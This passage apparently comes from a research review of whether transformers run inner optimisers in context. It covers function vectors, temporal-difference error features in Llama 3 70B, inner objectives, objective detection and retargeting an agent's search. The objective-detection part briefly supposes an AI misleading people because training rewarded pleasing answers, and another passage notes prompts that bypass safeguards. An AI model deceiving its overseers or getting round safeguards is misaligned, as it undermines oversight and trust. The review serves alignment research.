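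Function vectors are good evidence of task retrieval, at least on these tasks. The vector is an average over many prompts, so it can't encode a fit to the particular examples in any one of them. It works because the task is the same each time and the model can already do it. In the number-pair problem, where the multiplier changes from prompt to prompt, the average would carry no information about the current multiplier. An optimiser could still help produce the vector from the examples, but the experiments don't show how the model computes it.

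In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how few dimensions such information needs. They used 34 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, and gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples in each prompt. Its accuracy was 66.0% with good examples and 40.0% with spoiled ones. They then ran the model on a spoiled prompt and replaced part of the activation at the query, in layer 30 of 32, with the corresponding part from a good prompt.

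Replacing the whole activation restored accuracy to 65.5%. Replacing only 73 of its 4,096 dimensions, chosen in advance for their correlation with the targets, restored it to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Replacing the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect. In another test, the state for one relation was inserted while the model worked on a different one. The chosen dimensions redirected the answer 58.8% of the time, while random dimensions and dimensions taken from an unrelated task did so at most about 3% of the time.

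These are strong controls, and the result fits their theory, in which a model fits a regression in a few dimensions that all the tasks share. But it isn't evidence that Llama runs a regression. The activation is so close to the output that it may already contain the answer. The inserted state came from a run on the same query, so the 73 dimensions might carry "Paris" as well as, or instead of, "give the capital". Inserting them from a prompt about a different country would separate the two. Tang and colleagues also found that the task coordinates varied less between prompts as the number of examples grew from one to ten. That would happen if the model were estimating a rule, but also if the added examples were narrowing down which known relation the prompt used.

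### Prediction errors in Llama 3 70B

An optimiser needs some measure of its current error, and a study of trial-and-error learning comes closest to finding one in a language model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems, in which a learner chooses actions and receives rewards. Their candidate algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, it calculates the temporal-difference error $\delta$ and corrects the estimate:

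$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ discounts future rewards and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the learner values going left at 2. It goes left, gets no reward and arrives in a state where the best action is worth 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left turned out to be worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the error is $4.5 - 2 = 2.5$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the estimate rises by $0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$ to 2.5, so information about later rewards reaches earlier choices.

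In the first problem, Llama chose left or right twice in each round and got a reward only after the second choice, so it had to learn that some first choices lead to better second ones. Llama 3 70B often learned the best strategy, while the 8B version stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted the larger model's choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards, and much better than a model that repeated earlier choices.

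Demircan and colleagues then looked for the temporal-difference error inside the network with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few active features at a time. The hope is that each feature will stand for one thing. They trained one autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers and compared the features with the quantities in Q-learning. A feature in layer 34 matched the temporal-difference error best, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when the model received an unexpected reward or arrived in an unexpected state.

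Setting this one error feature to zero made Llama worse at the task and its choices less like those of Q-learning. Removing the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make its choices less like those of Q-learning. Setting the error feature to a strongly negative value instead of zero also made features in later layers track the values and errors less well.

The researchers found similar results on two other problems. In one, Llama predicted the next moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid, based on their earlier moves and rewards. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it wasn't just copying movements. Removing four features whose correlation with the error was at least 0.75 made its predictions clearly worse, while removing control features had little effect.

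The other problem had no rewards. Llama had to predict the next point in a random walk through a network of 15 named points. Temporal-difference learning can also learn which points tend to follow which over longer stretches, and its errors had a correlation of up to 0.60 with Llama's features. For a rival signal, how improbable each step was according to a learner that only counts transitions, the correlation reached 0.18. Removing the best-matching feature reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%. This loss is larger than it looks, because each point has only about four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right about a quarter of the time.

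This is better evidence of a learning procedure than a function vector, because a temporal-difference error is an intermediate quantity that is useful mainly for correcting an estimate. It also comes from a model trained on text, without any reinforcement learning problems designed to produce it. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the feature was the best match among a great many. The autoencoders were also specific to each task, and Demircan and colleagues don't know which circuits compute or use the errors.

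The control features are a weaker comparison than they could be. Removing a feature that has little to do with the task does little harm, whatever the model is doing. In the tasks with rewards, a feature that only registered a reward would correlate with the error, and removing it would also hurt performance. A stricter control would remove features that track the immediate reward equally well but don't track the error. The random-walk task avoids this problem because it has no rewards, though a feature there could still track some other kind of unexpected event.

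None of the interventions tested the update rule itself. Removing a feature shows that the model depends on it, but Q-learning also predicts how much each value should change. If someone raised the error by 1 after a particular action, the estimated value of that action should rise by $\alpha$, and an increase of 2 should have twice the effect. The values of unrelated actions should stay the same. If Llama's later choices changed in this way, the result would be hard to explain without an update rule like the one in the formula.

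## Working out what the optimiser is optimising

Suppose the tests so far have shown that a network builds pairs from its context, fits an implicit model to them and improves the fit from layer to layer. To predict what it will do on unfamiliar data, we also need to know its inner objective. We can't work that out from the update rule, because an update shows only which way the objective slopes at the points the network visits, and many objectives can slope the same way there.

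Linear attention is an extreme case because its update can be interpreted in three ways. It could be a gradient step on the dot-product objective, which has no minimum, or a first gradient step towards the minimum of squared error. It could also be an approximation of that minimum, since *Test-time regression* (2025) derives the same formula as the exact least-squares solution for keys that are uncorrelated and equally scaled, which real keys seldom are.

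The same behaviour can be attributed to either the objective or the optimiser. In many recent layers, old pairs lose influence as new ones arrive. *Test-time regression* derives this fading from an objective that gives old errors less weight, while *Proteus* (2026) treats it as part of the optimiser. If the weight halves with each new pair and the step size is the usual 0.1, both accounts give a multiplier of 0.9 for the number pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Engineers who design such a layer can say which account they meant, but for a trained transformer there may be no further fact about which is correct.

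### Telling objectives apart

If the initial model is zero, optimising the dot product and optimising squared error give different updates after the first step, because only squared error corrects the model in proportion to the remaining error. A researcher can look for this difference in the second and later layers, or in a network whose initial model isn't zero.

The loss is harder to identify from clean data, because squared error and absolute error have the same minimum when one rule fits every pair exactly. Adding an inconsistent pair, such as (1, 6), to the number pairs separates the two minima. The multiplier with the least squared error is then 2.67, while the one with the least absolute error is still 2. Raising the 6 to 12 increases the least-squares multiplier to 3.67 but leaves the other at 2. More generally, if a network runs a fixed number of gradient steps on squared error,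 or solves for the minimum, doubling the change to one target doubles the change in the answer. The dot product passes this test too, so the test can rule out squared error but can't establish it.

The objective also depends on what the network treats as an input and what it treats as a target. For their sequence-trained transformers, von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the inner objective at time $t$ is

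$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12 \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

The formula gives every neighbouring pair the same weight. In this account, the objective isn't defined until the early layers have bound the tokens, so a binding mistake makes the objective wrong even if every later layer works perfectly.

### Fitting the wrong pairs

The sequence-trained transformers made this kind of mistake when they received regression examples as alternating inputs and targets. They kept binding all neighbours, including each target to the next example's input. Binding all neighbours had been correct in training, because each observation there was both the target for the one before and the input for the one after.

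Given $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_3, y_3$, they therefore fit three correct pairs and two spurious ones, $y_1$ with $x_2$ and $y_2$ with $x_3$. The spurious pairs are useless because each new input is random and unrelated to the previous target.

A small example shows how this can make the error rise before it falls. Let the rule be to reverse the sign, and let the inputs be 1, −2, 1 and 2. Before each answer, fit one multiplier by least squares to all neighbouring pairs so far:

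| Complete examples seen | Query | Right answer | Fitted multiplier | Prediction | Error relative to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 150% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 67% |

The inputs were chosen to make the effect large, but its cause is general. After one example, there is one correct pair and one spurious pair, which the query completes, and the fit gives both equal weight. As examples accumulate, the correct pairs are consistent with one another, while the spurious ones tend to cancel out.

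The spurious pairs never stop distorting the fit, though. There are many of them, and because their inputs and targets are unrelated, they pull the fit towards zero. In the experiment, each rule was a random orthogonal matrix, and a calculation shows that least squares on all neighbouring pairs ends up at exactly half the true rule. Its predictions point in the right direction but are half as long as they should be, so the squared error levels off at a quarter of what predicting zero would give.

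Von Oswald and colleagues saw the early rise in both the transformers and the least-squares control. Least squares has no training history, so the pairs alone can produce the rise.

Language models sometimes show an early rise in error too, but it may have another cause. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, attribute it to task retrieval. In their model, training tasks come in groups. A few examples mostly change which group seems most likely, while many examples also shift the estimate within a group. Suppose the training data contained rising lines with inputs near 1 and falling lines with inputs near −1. A prompt about a falling line with inputs near 1 could at first point to the wrong group, and the error would rise until there were enough examples to learn the line itself.

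The same theory predicts that examples with wrong labels should help a model at first, by identifying the task, and harm it later, when it starts to fit the labels. Lin and Lee observed this in several language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. So an early rise in a language model isn't evidence of spurious pairs unless something rules out retrieval. Von Oswald and colleagues claim only to have found one cause of such a rise, and their explanation should be less likely in language models, because prompts usually put a line break or a label between examples.

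Tuning a separator token after each example reduced the damage. Adding a learned prefix, a second tuned token at the start of the sequence, seemed to help further with the first few examples. Both fixes change the network's input but not its weights, which is consistent with the fault lying in the pairs.

How the separator works is less clear. A separator made of zeros would remove the random targets and the early rise they cause. But each $y_i$ would then be an input with a target of zero, so exact least squares would still end at half the true rule. A separator that also corrects the size of the predictions must do something more, perhaps through the MLPs.

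Another of their experiments could test the objective further. They presented two regression tasks in a row and found that the transformers could learn the second after the first. Since $L_t$ weights old and new pairs equally, examples from the first task should keep distorting answers to the second. If they stop, the network is using a different objective, or at least a different set of pairs.

### Whether this is a misaligned objective

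The spurious pairs are consistent with the training objective, which penalised errors on every next element, including $x_2$ after $y_1$. They conflict with the aims of the people who later wanted regression and had no interest in predicting the inputs. They resemble, on a small scale, the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues feared, but that mismatch is with the training objective itself.

Still, the inner objective always differed from the training objective. The training objective is an average over all sequences and depends on the network's weights, whereas $L_t$ concerns past pairs in one sequence and depends on $\Phi$. Reducing $L_t$ helped to reduce the training objective because a single rule connected all neighbours in the training sequences. When a single rule no longer connected them, the network kept reducing $L_t$, although it had become a poor guide to the task. This is a harmless,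 small-scale example of what people feared, an inner objective that works as a stand-in during training and fails elsewhere.

The network failed on the new sequences because it ran its usual procedure on the wrong data. No amount of testing on sequences like those in training would have revealed the problem. Knowing which pairs the network used explained the failure and suggested a repair. Anwar and colleagues similarly argue that without understanding in-context learning in language models, it is hard to predict how a prompt will change a model's behaviour in deployment. A prompt might, for instance, enable dangerous capabilities or bypass safeguards.

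These experiments give no evidence that the optimiser has a goal about the outside world. Its objective is prediction error on the context, and the sum in $L_t$ covers only pairs that have already arrived. The network's output can't change those pairs, so the objective doesn't depend on the output's consequences. The same would be true of an optimiser of this kind in a language model, even though the model's outputs become part of its later context. The objective would have no term for future pairs, so making future text easier to predict would not lower it.

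It might be different with other objectives, but there is little evidence about those. Anwar and colleagues describe which inner objectives transformers can support as a key unknown. They consider the evidence overwhelming for simple supervised tasks but very limited for more complex ones. The regression results are therefore much more useful for practising how to detect inner objectives than for estimating how likely dangerous ones are.

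### Detecting the objectives of an agent

In regression, a researcher can write down the likely objectives and compare them. For a system that acts in the world, the list of possible objectives may be endless, and the algorithm may be unknown. *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation* (2023) argues that an overseer could prevent bad outcomes by detecting and evaluating every objective before the system achieves it. It assumes that an outcome such as successful deception requires a corresponding objective, which seems doubtful for some kinds of deception. If training favoured answers that people like to hear, a system could mislead them without having anything a detector would identify as an aim to deceive.

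*High-level interpretability* (2023) turns the idea into a research programme. It defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. The mechanism may be a search, as in a chess program, or something as simple as a thermostat. The programme assumes that the criterion must contain information about the target in the current situation, and that an overseer can find this information. For example, a network that heads for cheese in a maze must contain information about where the cheese is.

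The post tests this with probes on maze-solving networks. In the middle and later layers, the cheese's location was easier to read from a network trained to reach the cheese than from one trained to reach the top right corner or an untrained one. When the maze also contained a red gem, the cheese-seeking network contained about as much information about the gem's location as an untrained network. An overseer who knew that the target was either the cheese or the gem could therefore have correctly guessed that it was the cheese.

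The post acknowledges that the method has severe limits. It needs a list of possible targets in advance. It failed for the top right corner, because probes could find that location in every network. It can't locate the action-selection mechanism, beyond the expectation that this sits in the middle or later layers. The post also described probe scores as a proxy for mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), but they measure how easy the information is to use. A commenter pointed out that the description must be wrong, because the raw image always contains at least as much information as any later layer.

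Probes also can't distinguish a network that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it, since both need its location. The one-layer regression network has the same problem. Reversing the sign of its projection matrix turns a step that reduces squared error into one that increases it, and changes the prediction for the number pairs from 3 to −3. The keys, queries and values stay the same, and a linear probe trained on the output would do equally well in both cases. Only the direction of the update, or the behaviour it causes, distinguishes the two versions.

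### Retargeting a search

If someone could find an AI's search procedure and the place where its target is stored, they could also replace the target. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this "Just Retarget the Search". The researcher finds the AI's internal concept for something people want, such as what the user intends, then finds the search and makes that concept its target.

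The plan assumes that the AI has a usable concept of the desired target and that training produces a general-purpose search that works for many targets. The first assumption follows from some versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. If both assumptions hold, Wentworth argues, retargeting eliminates the problem of a wrong inner objective. Developers would still have to choose the target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. They would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search became dangerous.

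Most of the disagreement is about the general-purpose search. Searching takes a lot of computation, so an efficient system will rely on shortcuts, which may work for only one goal. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Mark Xu gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Someone who wanted it to hold as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, instead of winning, could reuse its search, but not its rules for judging whether a move helps to win or its stored endgame results.

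Wentworth replied to a similar objection that a system can generate shortcuts automatically by dropping constraints from a problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a helpful guide whatever the destination. People also manage to pursue very different tasks when a job requires it. These examples show that general methods for producing shortcuts exist, but not that they can compete with specialised ones, which was the subject of Xu's objection.

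Another commenter pointed out that retargeting is useless without excellent tools, whereas debate, a method in which AI systems criticise each other's answers, could benefit from weak ones. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that a system learns concepts only as precisely as its training requires. For example, an eighteenth-century altruist might ask whether animals have souls to decide whether to eat meat, and an accurate answer would have to replace the concept of a soul with something else. A retargeted AI may likewise behave well until it learns more, at which point its vague target could develop in several directions.

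*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a successful test. They studied a convolutional network, not a transformer, that had always found cheese near the top right corner in training. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, which changed the most likely move at a decision point in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in 11%.

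They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The control was only partial, since places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit. It's debatable whether this changed the network's goal, because after an edit to a channel that tracks the cheese, the network may still be seeking cheese but responding as if it were somewhere else.

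*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) used a more direct test on a transformer with about five million weights, trained with reinforcement learning for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game. Linear probes on its activations could predict which of several goals the agent was likely to be pursuing, but probes on the raw observations did just as well, because the situation usually made the best next action obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

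Changing weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on single goals, such as hunting cows, and transplanted the changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the fine-tuned copy on its goal. The researcher interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. Other researchers found that a different game-playing agent plans by searching from both ends, but that agent's environment makes retargeting infeasible.

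The post suggests that the lack of a general mechanism may matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned goals about almost anything from text. Retargeting would then mean selecting one of these goals, and it would work only if the agent had already learned the one people wanted.
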